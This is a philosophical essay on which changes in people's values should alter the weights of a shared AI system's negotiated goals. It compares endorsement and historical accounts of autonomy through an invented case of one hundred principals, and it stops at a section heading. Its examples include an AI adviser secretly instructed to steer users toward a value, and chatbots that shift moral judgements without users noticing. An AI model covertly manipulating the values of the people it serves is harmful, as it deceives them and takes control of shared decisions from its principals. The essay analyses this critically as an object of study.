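# Value change under AI influence: which changed values should count when a negotiated AI target is reweighted

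## The question: when a changed value asks for more weight

People who share an AI system often want different things from it. A town may use one to plan its land and a hospital network may use one to rank its patients, and the people in each case will disagree about what matters most. They can agree on a set of goals and give each goal a weight, a number that fixes how much it counts when goals conflict. Some of them will later come to value other things, and the AI systems they consult, confide in and are governed by may be part of the reason. The problem of value change under AI influence is to decide which of those changes should change the weights.

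A shared AI's principals are the people or groups whose values it exists to serve, and its negotiated target is the set of weighted goals they have agreed on. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate the standards it follows. They prefer many systems, each with its own agreed standards, to one system that works from a sum of everyone's preferences, so a target made of weighted goals reflects only part of their advice.

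*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) classifies possible aims for AI. An agreement like this is what it calls a procedural target, meaning that the AI should pursue the outcome of a certain procedure, such as a referendum or the vote of an elected delegation. That outcome can change if the same procedure is repeated a year later, whereas a target such as "benefit all sentient beings" stays the same whatever people come to think.

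### From support to weights

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) starts from the textbook form of a shared target, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Each principal has a utility function U, which scores how good that principal considers an outcome, and the AI picks the option with the highest weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. Suppose one side wants economic growth and has weight 0.6, while the other wants conservation and has weight 0.4. A new industrial park scores 10 for the first side and 0 for the second, a nature reserve scores 0 and 10, and a mixed plan scores 5.5 for both. The park wins with 6 points, against 5.5 for the mixed plan and 4 for the reserve. If the weights are swapped, the reserve wins, even though the options and each side's scores are the same.

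Much depends on where the weights come from. A moral parliament is one way to set them. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) set it out formally. It is meant for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a chamber in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence, or degree of belief, in it. In the paper's example, a diner called Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of 100 seats, she gives 40 to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 to one that adds vertebrates such as pigs, 10 to one that adds all animals, and 20 to a flat rule against eating pork.

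The delegates bargain before they vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so the others have reason to make concessions for even ten delegates' votes. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because, although few delegates like it best, nobody strongly objects to it, while pie and clams each have firm opponents.

The same device can be adapted for a group by allotting seats according to how many people hold each value. But this gives anyone who wants a different result a reason to try to change other people's values. The original did not have this difficulty, because Kira's delegates represent only her own credences.

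Bargaining can also produce proportional weight, without proportional seats. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining approach to charitable giving in which each charity's share of the money follows the donor's credence in the theories that recommend it. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people state their weights and how far they will concede. Their model sets the penalty for moving someone's weight on a value by dividing the distance moved by one minus the starting weight, then squaring the result. In their travel example, one friend gives safety a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2. Shifting each weight by 0.1 gives the first friend four times the penalty, which fits the common view that people concede less on values they care about more.

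People who cannot reach an agreement within their stated limits end up in separate groups with separate agreements. Principals who share a single AI cannot split up this way, so they have reason to fight over the weights.

### Why the weights come up again

Newberry and Ord leave open when a moral parliament should reconvene and when it may repeal what it decided. The case for reconvening at some point is strong. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project had built AI, given it their own values, and deployed it as widely as language models are now. Its values would look repressive today, and its continued use would hold later generations to the moral consensus of the 1950s, a problem called value lock-in. The obvious protection is reweighting, which means changing the weights in a negotiated target because principals'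 values have changed.

Freedman's own remedy is a jury of small statistical models, each representing one person's preferences. The AI drafts several answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. At intervals, new people answer a short set of questions, models of them join the jury, and the oldest jurors leave. In a simulation with three juries of invented people, from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, each jury chose a different answer to a question about gender equality. Freedman set the jurors' moral weights by hand, so the result isn't evidence about history, but it does show how closely the output depends on who is on the jury.

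The method succeeds if the jury stays close to the current population. If values drift by at most δ in each round and the jury spans the last ω rounds, the lag adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between jury and population, so a jury that spans fewer rounds lags less. Freedman deliberately leaves open whether a population moved because individuals changed their minds or because different individuals joined it. The reasons people changed their minds don't affect the calculation either. If a campaign of deceit changed the values of a tenth of the population, the method would treat the change as drift, and the jury would shift with it.

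Letting weights follow every change in values is a reasonable simplification for someone who wants to make updating easy, but as a rule for reweighting, it gives a share of control over the AI to anyone who can change the principals' values, including whoever runs the AI. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short directed conversations shifted people's moral judgements while they stayed unaware of the intent to persuade.

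### Cause, legitimacy and merit

Suppose a principal who used to put growth first now puts conservation first, and wants the negotiated target reweighted to reflect this. Someone might object that an AI caused the change, that the change came about in an unacceptable way, or that conservation is the worse value. People tend to conflate these objections when they argue, but each raises a separate question.

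An AI can cause a change that nobody would object to. For example, it translates a book about river ecology, and the principal reads it and over the next months comes to care about rivers, which she would not have done without the translation. A human con artist without a computer can also cause a change that most people would call illegitimate. The merit of the new value is separate from how the change came about. A fraudulent charity may leave a donor with a real and lasting concern for the poor, while a patient, well-informed person may think for years and arrive at a petty value.

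Dale and Saad use a thought experiment, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, that helps distinguish origin from merit. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce exactly that belief. The discovery removes your justification for the belief without showing that it is false, since it might be true by coincidence. Dale and Saad then ask whether evolution is to human values what the pill is to the belief. The parallel with reweighting is only partial, because justifying a belief is different from deciding whether a value should carry weight in a shared agreement. But a bad origin can similarly undermine a value's standing while leaving its merit an open question.

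A change of value is legitimate if it came about in a way that lets it count in a reweighting. Legitimacy depends only on the process, and there is a practical reason to base the weights on process and not on merit. The principals negotiated because they could not agree on which values were better, so a rule that admitted only changes for the better would require an answer they did not have. Supporters of growth, for example, would see every move towards conservation as a change for the worse.

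Causation fails as a test for a different reason. It is too broad, since a rule that discounted every change in which AI had a part would discount the reader of the translated book, and before long might discount nearly everybody. AI involvement is a reason to examine how a change happened, but it isn't enough to predict what the examination will find.

### Beliefs, moods and values

Asking whether a change of value was legitimate makes sense only if a value has changed, and two other things can look like such a change.

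The first kind of change is a change of belief about facts. Suppose a supporter of growth learns that a planned dam will silt up within ten years, and she turns against it. She still wants growth but has a better idea of how to get it. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put it, when people's beliefs change, what they find instrumentally valuable changes too. She therefore still counts as a supporter of growth when the target is reweighted.

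Differences in belief can also shift weights, even when nobody's values change. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that deal. Critch and Russell prove that when principals start with different beliefs, a deal that can't be improved for one without making another worse off will generally shift priority over time towards those whose beliefs predicted events better. This differs from a reweighting that revises the deal, because Alice and Bob agreed to the shift at the start and their values stay the same throughout.

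A shift in which preferences are strongest at the moment can also look like a change in values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with short-term wants on top, then practical goals, then commitments bound up with identity, and lasting values at the bottom. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and what risks they accept. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. These effects need not change the lower layers.

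Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral answers change over a short time. They asked 404 people over three to five sessions to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. These rates are specific to kidney choices and will not transfer to a choice between growth and conservation. Still, a parliament that polled its principals once and took the answers at face value would probably mistake some noise for real changes in their values.

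Asking again later would filter out some of the noise, but a harder problem would remain. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, or they might have been working out what they really thought, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone. The researchers want AI to follow "legitimate" changes and ignore arbitrary ones, and they ask whether it should align with the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some mixture. The arbitrary changes they have in mind are mostly accidental effects of fatigue and attention. A change that someone else set out to produce is a different case, and it may be perfectly stable.

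### How values change

Lasting changes come about in ordinary ways, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name five: learning, reflection, drift, adaptation and volition. The examples below show how each might look in a principal who moves from growth to conservation.

- Learning: she spends a summer near a restored wetland and discovers that she loves it. People learn about themselves as well as about the world, and finding out what they enjoy can change what they value for its own sake.
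- Reflection: she notices that she has always wanted growth for her grandchildren's sake, thinks about what else they will need, and revises her priorities.
- Drift: her concerns shift little by little over the years, and she could not name an argument or a decision that did it.
- Adaptation: her preferences settle around what is available to her. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made this route well known, especially for people whose circumstances are oppressive.
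- Volition: she decides to become someone who cares about nature and goes about it on purpose, much as a person may practise an art form in order to appreciate it better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide this list in two. When preferences change through learning or reasoning, an AI system can aim for what the person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. They reserve "genuine value change" for the other cases, where the new preferences are no better informed and no more rational than the old. They add that serving a person's current preferences isn't a safe alternative, because it risks shifting or manipulating those preferences in undesirable ways. Avoiding that would require an account of which value changes are legitimate, and they say it is not obvious how to give one.

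The five routes don't divide neatly into good and bad. A person can learn from a source that has left out half the facts. Someone else can steer her reflection by choosing which questions come up. Drift may be innocent, or it may follow a feed that a company tuned for its own ends. Some people defend even adaptation, since part of growing up is ceasing to want what one cannot have. Knowing the route helps an assessor decide what to examine, but the verdict still depends on how the particular change happened.

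### One hundred principals

The rest of the argument uses an invented example. One hundred principals share an AI system, and each holds one seat in a moral parliament. At the founding, 60 principals favor economic growth and 40 favor conservation, and the negotiated target is weighted to match. When the principals review their positions a year later, 20 of the 60 have moved from growth to conservation, and nobody has moved the other way. If every seat follows its holder, the balance is now 40 for growth and 60 for conservation.

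The twenty came to their new value in three different ways.

- Group 1, eight people, talked with an AI that declared its purpose and argued both sides.
- Group 2, six people, confided in an AI adviser. Someone had secretly instructed the adviser to move them towards conservation.
- Group 3, six people, lost interest in growth after an AI-run planning system had made the projects they wanted unavailable. No one tried to persuade them of anything.

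We assume that all twenty are sincere and give the same answer when asked again some weeks later. We also assume that their values have changed, not just their forecasts about which projects will work.

AI had a part in all three histories and the new value is the same for all twenty, so neither AI's involvement nor the value's merit separates the groups. If some of these changes should count and others should not, the difference must be in how they came about. The verdicts matter even before there is a rule for turning them into weights. If a change that does not count leaves the seat with growth, conservation needs eleven of the twenty for a majority, which any two groups can supply together but no group can supply alone.

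## The view that present endorsement is enough

On the endorsement account, a value is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection now, whatever its origin. This makes the three histories in the case of the hundred principals irrelevant. If all twenty now endorse conservation on reflection, all twenty seats move, regardless of what instructions the adviser had or which projects the planning system blocked. The account belongs to a family of views that test a person's values by things like reflective endorsement or coherence. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, treats that family as the mainstream while arguing against it.

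The best-known source for the account is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who was writing about free will and moral responsibility. He did not have to decide how much weight each person's values should get, and part of the argument is weaker when giving one person more weight leaves another with less.

### Wanting to want

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do one thing or another. A person usually has several that conflict, and Frankfurt uses "will" for the one that moves her to act. People can also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand the patients better, but not want to act on it. If someone wants a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order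 volition.

In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Taylor (2010) gives the example of Dennis, who is on a diet and wants the chocolate gateau but also wants to decline it and go home. He wants to act on the second desire, and he does.

Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with refraining. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. By taking a side, a person identifies with a desire and makes it more truly her own.

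Endorsement in this sense requires more than a current preference. A principal might notice that she leans towards conservation whenever she has been talking to her AI adviser, and wish she didn't. Like the unwilling addict, she has a desire she doesn't want to have, so it would not count however strong it became. The endorsement account can therefore reject some AI-influenced changes without examining their history.

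*Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005), drawn from his 2004 lectures, adds a way to tell a value from a passing want. In its example, a person may be willing to act on an idle urge to flick away a crumb, yet she wouldn't mind if the urge vanished. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to feel it as a lapse if the desire fades. A parliament that used this test would ask its principals which goal they prefer and also whether they would mind ceasing to care about it.

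### Where the series stops

If a first-order desire needs a second-order desire to back it, the second-order desire seems to need backing too, and so on without end. The philosopher Gary Watson raised this objection in 1975. He asked why a person could not be a wanton about her second-order desires, meaning that she just happens to have them.

Frankfurt had already replied in his 1971 paper that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, so someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work has no further question to settle. Watson thought this arbitrary, since refusing to ask further questions does not give the last answer any authority.

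Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, discusses two later replies to the regress. One compares commitment to checking a sum. A person could recalculate forever, but once she has a result and no remaining doubt, she expects every further check to confirm it and can reasonably stop. The other reply, from a 1992 paper, replaces the decision with satisfaction. A person is satisfied with her desires when she has no interest in changing them, which requires no extra belief, feeling or act of approval. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, explains why this ends the regress: if satisfaction were a further attitude, she would have to be satisfied with that attitude too.

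Both critics accept that the regress stops, or may stop, but object to the consequences. Rostbøll finds it hard to tell the satisfied person from the wanton, who also does nothing about his desires. Frankfurt answers that the satisfied person's lack of interest in change must come from understanding and evaluating her own condition, but Rostbøll doubts that anyone can evaluate her condition without taking a stance on it. Peeters adds that depression, boredom or laziness could produce the same lack of resistance.

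The regress seems a minor problem for reweighting. A parliament has to stop asking somewhere, and it is sensible to stop once a principal has thought it over and has no doubts left. The solution is more troubling, because Frankfurt allows in his lectures that a person can accept her desires "in weary resignation" and still make them her own. That might describe the six people in Group 3, who lost their projects.

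The comparison with arithmetic has its own weakness, because checking a calculation is worthwhile only if the checker can do arithmetic. Someone who learned a faulty multiplication table will get the same wrong answer every time and grow more confident with each check. Similarly, if an influence has changed the standards a person uses to review her desires, her lack of doubt is poor evidence that the review went well.

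### Why origins drop out

Frankfurt deliberately breaks with Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to make them. For Frankfurt, a person becomes responsible for a trait by identifying with it, whoever or whatever caused it. He thinks her present effort to manage herself is what matters, "not the story of how we came to be in the situation".

On this view, a value's origin counts neither for nor against it, whether the value is self-made or came from outside. Suppose a principal spent years training herself to love nature but now renounces that love and struggles against it. She is still responsible for having produced it, but no longer for its hold on her.

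This view rests on the idea that the causes of what people want go back long before they were born, so a rule that disqualified every value with outside causes would disqualify all of them. Frankfurt thinks that causes beyond a person's control, or even chance, could bring her desires into line with what she wants to want, and that she would then have as much freedom as anyone can conceive of.

Someone else could have implanted a person's higher-order desires too. Christman (1991) notes in *Autonomy and Personal History* that conditioning can be so strong that it shapes a person's identification with her desires, even after she learns where they came from. Requiring her desires to fit together over a whole life would not help, because a manipulator could arrange that as well. The philosopher Alfred Mele designed his cases of implanted values to exploit this weakness.

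Frankfurt accepts the consequence. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he supposes that another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. The addict and that person may then both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. Frankfurt compares this to a light that either of two switches can turn on. If two people, unaware of each other, flick both switches at the same moment, each is fully responsible for turning on the light. By the same reasoning, the manipulator's guilt does not make the desire any less the addict's own.

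Frankfurt's view is at least coherent as an account of responsibility, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same act. But the number of seats in a parliament is fixed, so when conservation gains a seat, growth loses one. If Group 2's six seats move to conservation, whoever instructed the adviser gains at the expense of the principals who still favour growth. Someone could therefore agree with Frankfurt that the six now own their new value and still deny that it should change the weights.

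### Dworkin's extra condition

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed a similar hierarchy but did not think endorsement was enough. As Rodríguez Apólito (2020) explains in *Limiting Heteronomy*, Dworkin added the condition of procedural independence, which requires a person's endorsement to come about without the kinds of interference that undermine her judgement. His main examples are manipulation, deception and withholding relevant information. Education, training in logic and the example of role models are acceptable, and may improve a person's ability to reflect. A person can also fail the condition because she is unable to view her situation critically and rationally.

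An endorsement account that includes Dworkin's condition of procedural independence is already partly historical. Two principals could have the same present states of mind, with matching desires at every level, even though one came to value conservation through a good teacher and the other through an adviser who hid half the evidence. The condition would still distinguish them, and applying it requires finding out how each came to value conservation.

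Dworkin's account of independence is also incomplete. Rodríguez Apólito observes that Dworkin mostly lists cases in which independence fails, without fully defining it, and the border with ordinary upbringing is hard to draw. The philosopher Robert Noggle points out that standard ways of raising children include conditioning, imitation, blind obedience and the uncritical acceptance of whatever parents and teachers say. If those methods are compatible with independence, defenders of an AI adviser will ask why its gentler methods are not compatible with it too.

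### The political case against asking

A defender of the pure endorsement account can treat this difficulty as a reason to leave history out altogether. This case is strongest as a political argument about what principals may fairly do to each other, and it doesn't depend on Frankfurt's theory of the will.

This view starts from the premise that everyone's values have causes they didn't choose. The forty principals who favoured conservation from the beginning got that value from somewhere, perhaps from a childhood near a river or a persuasive schoolteacher. The forty who still favour growth got theirs from somewhere too. Questioning only the twenty who changed would hold them to a standard the other eighty never had to meet.

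Democracies also generally count votes without asking how voters formed their opinions. A woman who votes as her parents did has one vote, and so does a man who believed a misleading leaflet. Courts sometimes annul an election because of fraud or bribery, but they usually order a new vote without examining how each citizen formed her views. One good reason for this restraint is that officials with the power to discount badly formed opinions would be tempted to use it mainly against their opponents.

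The hundred principals would face the same temptation. A panel that rejected ten of the twenty changes could deny conservation its majority, which would give the panel as much power over the outcome as someone able to change ten people's minds. Any member who favoured growth would have a motive to find fault with the changes.

An inquiry can also insult the people it is supposed to protect. Knutzen discusses the philosopher Thomas Hill's well-known example of a wife who devotes herself to her husband's wishes, forms few interests of her own, and is glad and proud to live that way. Dworkin counts her as autonomous because she freely chooses to defer. Many readers will suspect that her upbringing shaped this choice, but a panel that excluded her opinions on those grounds would be one more authority deciding what she really thinks. Rodríguez Apólito, who wants a theory of autonomy that can criticise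 oppression, likewise warns against making oppression worse by disregarding how oppressed people see their own lives.

These arguments are serious, but they are stronger against a panel that inspects individual people's minds than against rules about methods of influence. Democracies that do not question voters still outlaw bribery and regulate campaign spending, so they do much of their policing before anyone votes. Principals who have no such rules for their AI advisers cannot justify leaving people's values unexamined by pointing only to how democracies treat voters. Enforcing a rule against secret instructions, for example, would require examining the adviser's instructions, which is much less intrusive than examining the six people who trusted it.

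If no panel asks how the principals' values changed, power stays with whoever can influence the principals unobserved. Whether that is worse than giving a panel power depends on the panel and on the influence. But a panel can at least publish its reasons and hear appeals, which the person who secretly instructed the adviser did not do.

### How the twenty come out

On the pure endorsement account, all twenty changes count if the people who changed endorse them. Group 1 poses no difficulty. The secret instructions given to Group 2's adviser help explain how its six members came to hold their present values, but the account disregards how values were formed. Group 3's changes also count if its members are satisfied with what they now want. If one of them wished she still cared about growth, her change would not count, but because of that wish and not because of the planning system. With all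 twenty seats moved, conservation leads by 60 to 40.

Dworkin's condition would exclude Group 2, and conservation would still lead by 54 to 46. Group 3 is harder to judge. Nobody deceived its members, but losing their projects might have left them unable to think critically about their situation. If it did, and their seats also stayed with growth, growth would keep its majority by 52 to 48.

The endorsement account also gives whoever instructed Group 2's adviser an awkward incentive to keep the instructions secret. Suppose the group's members discovered the instructions and were so angry that they disowned their new value and endorsed growth again. The account would then return their seats to growth, since present endorsement is what counts. Until then, the seats belong to conservation, and whoever gave the instructions keeps the extra weight.

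## The historical view: how the value was acquired

On a historical account, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she came to hold it. The secret instructions to Group 2's adviser would count against the change even if nobody ever discovered them, although a parliament could not act until it discovered them. The philosopher John Christman developed such an account in *Autonomy and Personal History* and revised it until 2009. Alfred Mele, an early critic, agreed that history matters but disagreed with Christman about how it matters.

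Like Frankfurt, Christman accepts that everyone's values have outside causes, so his account has to separate influences that leave a person governing herself from those that don't. Hypnosis and subliminal messages change what a person wants but leave her free to do it, so freedom in the everyday sense is the wrong measure. These influences threaten what philosophers call autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains as, roughly, the capacity to run one's life on motives one takes as one's own.

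### Christman's conditions of 1991

The original account has three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*.

Under the first condition, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention while it developed and did not resist, or if she would not have resisted had she paid attention. She has to accept the process, which is different from approving of the desire. Suppose a principal joins a birdwatching club to please a friend, notices that she is starting to care about marshes, and lets it happen. She meets the condition directly. Most people never watch their values form, so most cases depend on the hypothetical half. If a principal would have closed an app had she seen how it chose her articles, a value she acquired from using it fails the condition.

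Christman also requires that the lack of resistance not be due to something that inhibits self-reflection. This excludes people who did not resist because they were drugged, hypnotised or too frightened to think. Without this requirement, a desire implanted by a skilled conditioner could pass the resistance condition, because the conditioner could remove the victim's resistance along with her old desire. The requirement also lets Christman answer the regress problem in Frankfurt's theory, since a person's acceptance needs no further acceptance behind it as long as she was in a fit state to reflect.

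Finally, the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. For Christman, minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs contain no manifest inconsistency and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers parks to roads and roads to factories, she also prefers parks to factories. These conditions exclude someone who accepts a change only because she holds two plainly contradictory beliefs or is hiding her real motive from herself. Christman rejects a stricter standard that would require objectively good reasons for a person's desire, because it would separate autonomy from the judgements real people make.

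Because the bar is low, a badly misinformed person can pass. A principal who trusts an adviser's one-sided figures may have consistent beliefs, so the account can exclude her new value only on the ground that she would have resisted.

Christman objects to the simpler approach of listing forbidden processes because, for any process on the list, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. A smoker, for example, may hire a hypnotist to rid her of the taste for cigarettes. A parliament that banned every value formed in conversation with a persuasive AI would make the same mistake about a principal who had sought out the strongest case against her own view.

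### Alice's craving

Mele's main objection is that a value can start out as a person's own and later stop being so. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. She watches the craving develop and welcomes it. Later she realises the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought, judges it best to get rid of the craving, and finds that she can't. On Christman's 1991 account, the craving is still autonomous and always will be, because its history cannot change. Mele thinks it obvious that Alice no longer governs herself in this respect.

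He therefore distinguishes autonomy in developing a desire, in possessing it, and in how it affects what one does. In 1993 he proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she either can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so. The second option covers people like Martin Luther, who could not have given up his convictions (he reportedly declared that he could do no other) but had no wish to.

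This does not require a mind without conflict. Mele describes a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and briefly, weakly wants not to run. Because spectators have played pranks before, she has a policy of ignoring such shouts, and she runs. The stray desire doesn't make her running any less her own. A principal who occasionally feels a brief desire for growth is in much the same position.

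Weimer thinks Mele's proposal is still too weak. He imagines another addicted researcher, who has enormous willpower and access to good treatment and could quit if she decided to, but who will never decide to because her addiction prevents her from considering the question rationally. Weimer would therefore also require that a person can recognise and weigh evidence that calls for a review of her values. If someone had shown Luther the night before his hearing that a translator had forged the passages he relied on, and he had been unable to take this in, his firmness would look less like self-government.

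That addition complicates reweighting, because a single check at the time of the change is not enough. A principal might come to favour conservation through open discussion and then spend years with an AI companion that filters out all contrary evidence, which the check would miss.

Christman partly conceded, telling Mele in correspondence that he wanted the rationality condition to cover a person's present state as well as her past reflection. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he also extended the account from desires to values, character traits and other states of mind, and admitted that two problems remained. First, what a person would have done had she paid attention may depend on irrelevant accidents, such as (to supply an example) whether she had slept badly. Second, a person's view of a trait can differ from her view of how she got it. Someone may love playing the piano but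 hate her teacher's methods. If she would have resisted those methods, the 1991 account implies that her love of the piano is not autonomous, which seems wrong.

### Pat, Paul and implanted values

Mele's own account begins with people who have the same values but acquired them differently. De Marco (2021) describes one such pair in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*. Pat and Paul are both mediocre fathers. Pat feels guilty about it and spends years making himself a better father, while Paul is content with his selfishness. One night scientists copy much of Pat's system of values into Paul and erase Paul's competing values. Paul wakes up surprised that he cares about his daughter's education and has lost interest in a new car. He thinks it over, decides that he has finally seen what matters, and takes out a large loan for her college fees. Pat also takes out a large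 loan for his own daughter's college fees.

Both men reflect, respond to reasons and wholeheartedly endorse what they do. Mele judges that Pat acts freely and Paul does not. Because Paul's new values are an improvement, distaste for them cannot explain why people object to what the scientists did.

Mele attributes the difference to bypassing, which means influencing someone without engaging her capacity to weigh reasons. The scientists bypassed Paul's capacities to assess his values, revise them and identify with them. But Mele does not think bypassing alone makes a value foreign. De Marco points out that small influences of this kind happen all day. Bad digestion can shift a person's attention, and a spike in blood sugar can affect a decision. If a theory treated every such influence as destroying freedom, it would leave people with very little freedom.

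In 1995 Mele therefore proposed that a person is compelled to have a value, in his special sense, if she acquired it through bypassing and is now practically unable to shed it. He made exceptions for someone who arranged the bypassing herself, and for someone who has or had other values that would support the new one. His latest condition is narrower and fits Paul closely. For years, Paul's values ruled out even wanting to make such a sacrifice, and he was responsible for having those values. Sudden bypassing, without his consent, then changed them so radically that he either cannot now choose otherwise or can do so only because of other implanted values.

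Bypassing does not require a manipulator. Philosophers also discuss "machine induction", in which a natural force produces exactly the change that the scientists produced in Paul. Xiaofei Liu argues that such cases favour theories that focus on the manipulator, and De Marco replies that they give a bypassing theorist no reason to switch. If De Marco is right, an AI system could bypass a person's judgement even if neither it nor its makers meant to change her values.

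Mele's conditions fit milder cases poorly. Group 2 changed over months of conversation, and its members could probably lose their new value in ordinary ways, such as hearing a good argument for growth. Neither version of the conditions would exclude them. Mele offers the latest condition only to explain why people like Paul are not free, so a value it does not exclude has not passed a general test.

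### What the endorsement theorist answers

Some defenders of the endorsement account look for a difference in what the two fathers are like now. Weimer reports David Shoemaker's suggestion that implanted values are not a person's own because she cannot critically examine or alter them. Weimer replies that the scientists could leave that ability intact. They would only need to make the new values central to her identity, so that she judges everything else by them and rarely questions them.

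Others deny that there is a difference to explain. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) reports that Frankfurt held to this answer despite the criticism. Talbert reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In one of Mele's cases, manipulators turn a kind woman called Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if Beth then hurts someone out of malice, her victim can reasonably blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and hers is real wherever it came from.

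One could make a parallel argument for counting Paul's new values. He will now be miserable if his daughter can't go to college, and ignoring this would frustrate the present Paul for the sake of a past Paul who no longer exists. This is a good reason to consider what would make Paul's life go well, but a weaker reason to give his new values more control over a shared AI. A parliament can take his happiness into account, as it would anyone's, without reassigning his seat to his new values.

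### The revised account of 2009

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked how a person would regard a value now if she knew how she had acquired it. Previously, he had asked whether she would have resisted at the time. Quante quotes Christman's conditions in full in *Autonomous by default* (2012). They apply to basic values and commitments that organise a person's life, and fall into two groups.

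Two conditions concern competence. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on the value, which takes social, bodily and emotional skills as well as intellectual ones. She must also have the general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other motives.

The rest describe an imagined reflection, which is Christman's test of non-alienation. Suppose she thought about the value at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of the history that produced it. The value is her own if she would not then be alienated from it and nothing distorts the reflection. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that the value couldn't be part of an acceptable story of her life.

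Alienation in this sense is stronger than regret. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman describes an alienated person as feeling constricted by a trait as if by an outside force, and wanting to reject it, change it and resist its effects. He imagines a revolutionary whose devotion comes entirely from having been tortured by kidnappers, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown her cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt even before she learns it. Someone who decides that her parents were too strict is not alienated from the character they gave her if she still accepts it.

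The revision handles the cases of the pianist, who can go on loathing her teacher and keep her music, and Alice, who repudiates her craving but cannot get rid of it. Luther meets the revised condition because Christman does not require people to be able to give up their deepest commitments. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman thought that requirement unrealistic for people whose commitments define them.

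Paul is a harder case. Weimer doubts that the test can distinguish him from Pat, because Paul's response to the news would come from his present state of mind, which the scientists designed, and he might even thank them. Christman can reply that the implanted values distort Paul's reflection. His own examples of distortion include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to ask questions. But then the verdict depends on the ban on distortion, and someone has to specify when a value used in reflection also distorts it.

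The reviewer objects instead that, because the reflection is hypothetical, a person who has never examined her life can count as fully autonomous. Other people must also work out what she would have concluded, which is hard to reconcile with Christman's insistence that citizens should speak for themselves. A parliament can reduce this problem by telling its principals what happened and asking them what they conclude, unless the records are missing or the principal has died.

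### Autonomous by default

Quante finds the idea of alienation ambiguous. Christman sometimes seems to exclude only deep alienation, which leaves a person unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. That is a very low standard for autonomy. But if any degree of alienation were enough to disqualify a value, the test would be as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement it was meant to replace. Most people are between these extremes. For example, a principal may find her new zeal for conservation tiresome and wish it were milder, but live with it.

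Quante also doubts that a negative verdict on one's own traits shows a lack of autonomy. A man who examines his own impatience and condemns it is governing himself. On this view, autonomy depends on a person's ability to evaluate herself, whether she approves, disapproves or leaves the question open. Deep alienation is incompatible with autonomy because it damages her ability to function.

Quante proposes instead that people treat one another as autonomous by default, and that anyone with sufficient reason may challenge this in a particular case. Philosophers can then keep identifying things that defeat autonomy without having to find a complete list of conditions. The proposal fits the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's constraint that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults who are free of debilitating pathologies and oppressive conditions.

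Under this structure all twenty principals would keep their new values unless someone raised a specific doubt. This answers the complaint that a historical account requires interrogating everyone who changes her mind. However, it relies on somebody noticing the trouble, and the members of Group 2 don't know they have anything to complain about because the instructions were secret. How well the default works therefore depends on the parliament's access to the adviser's records.

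### First values

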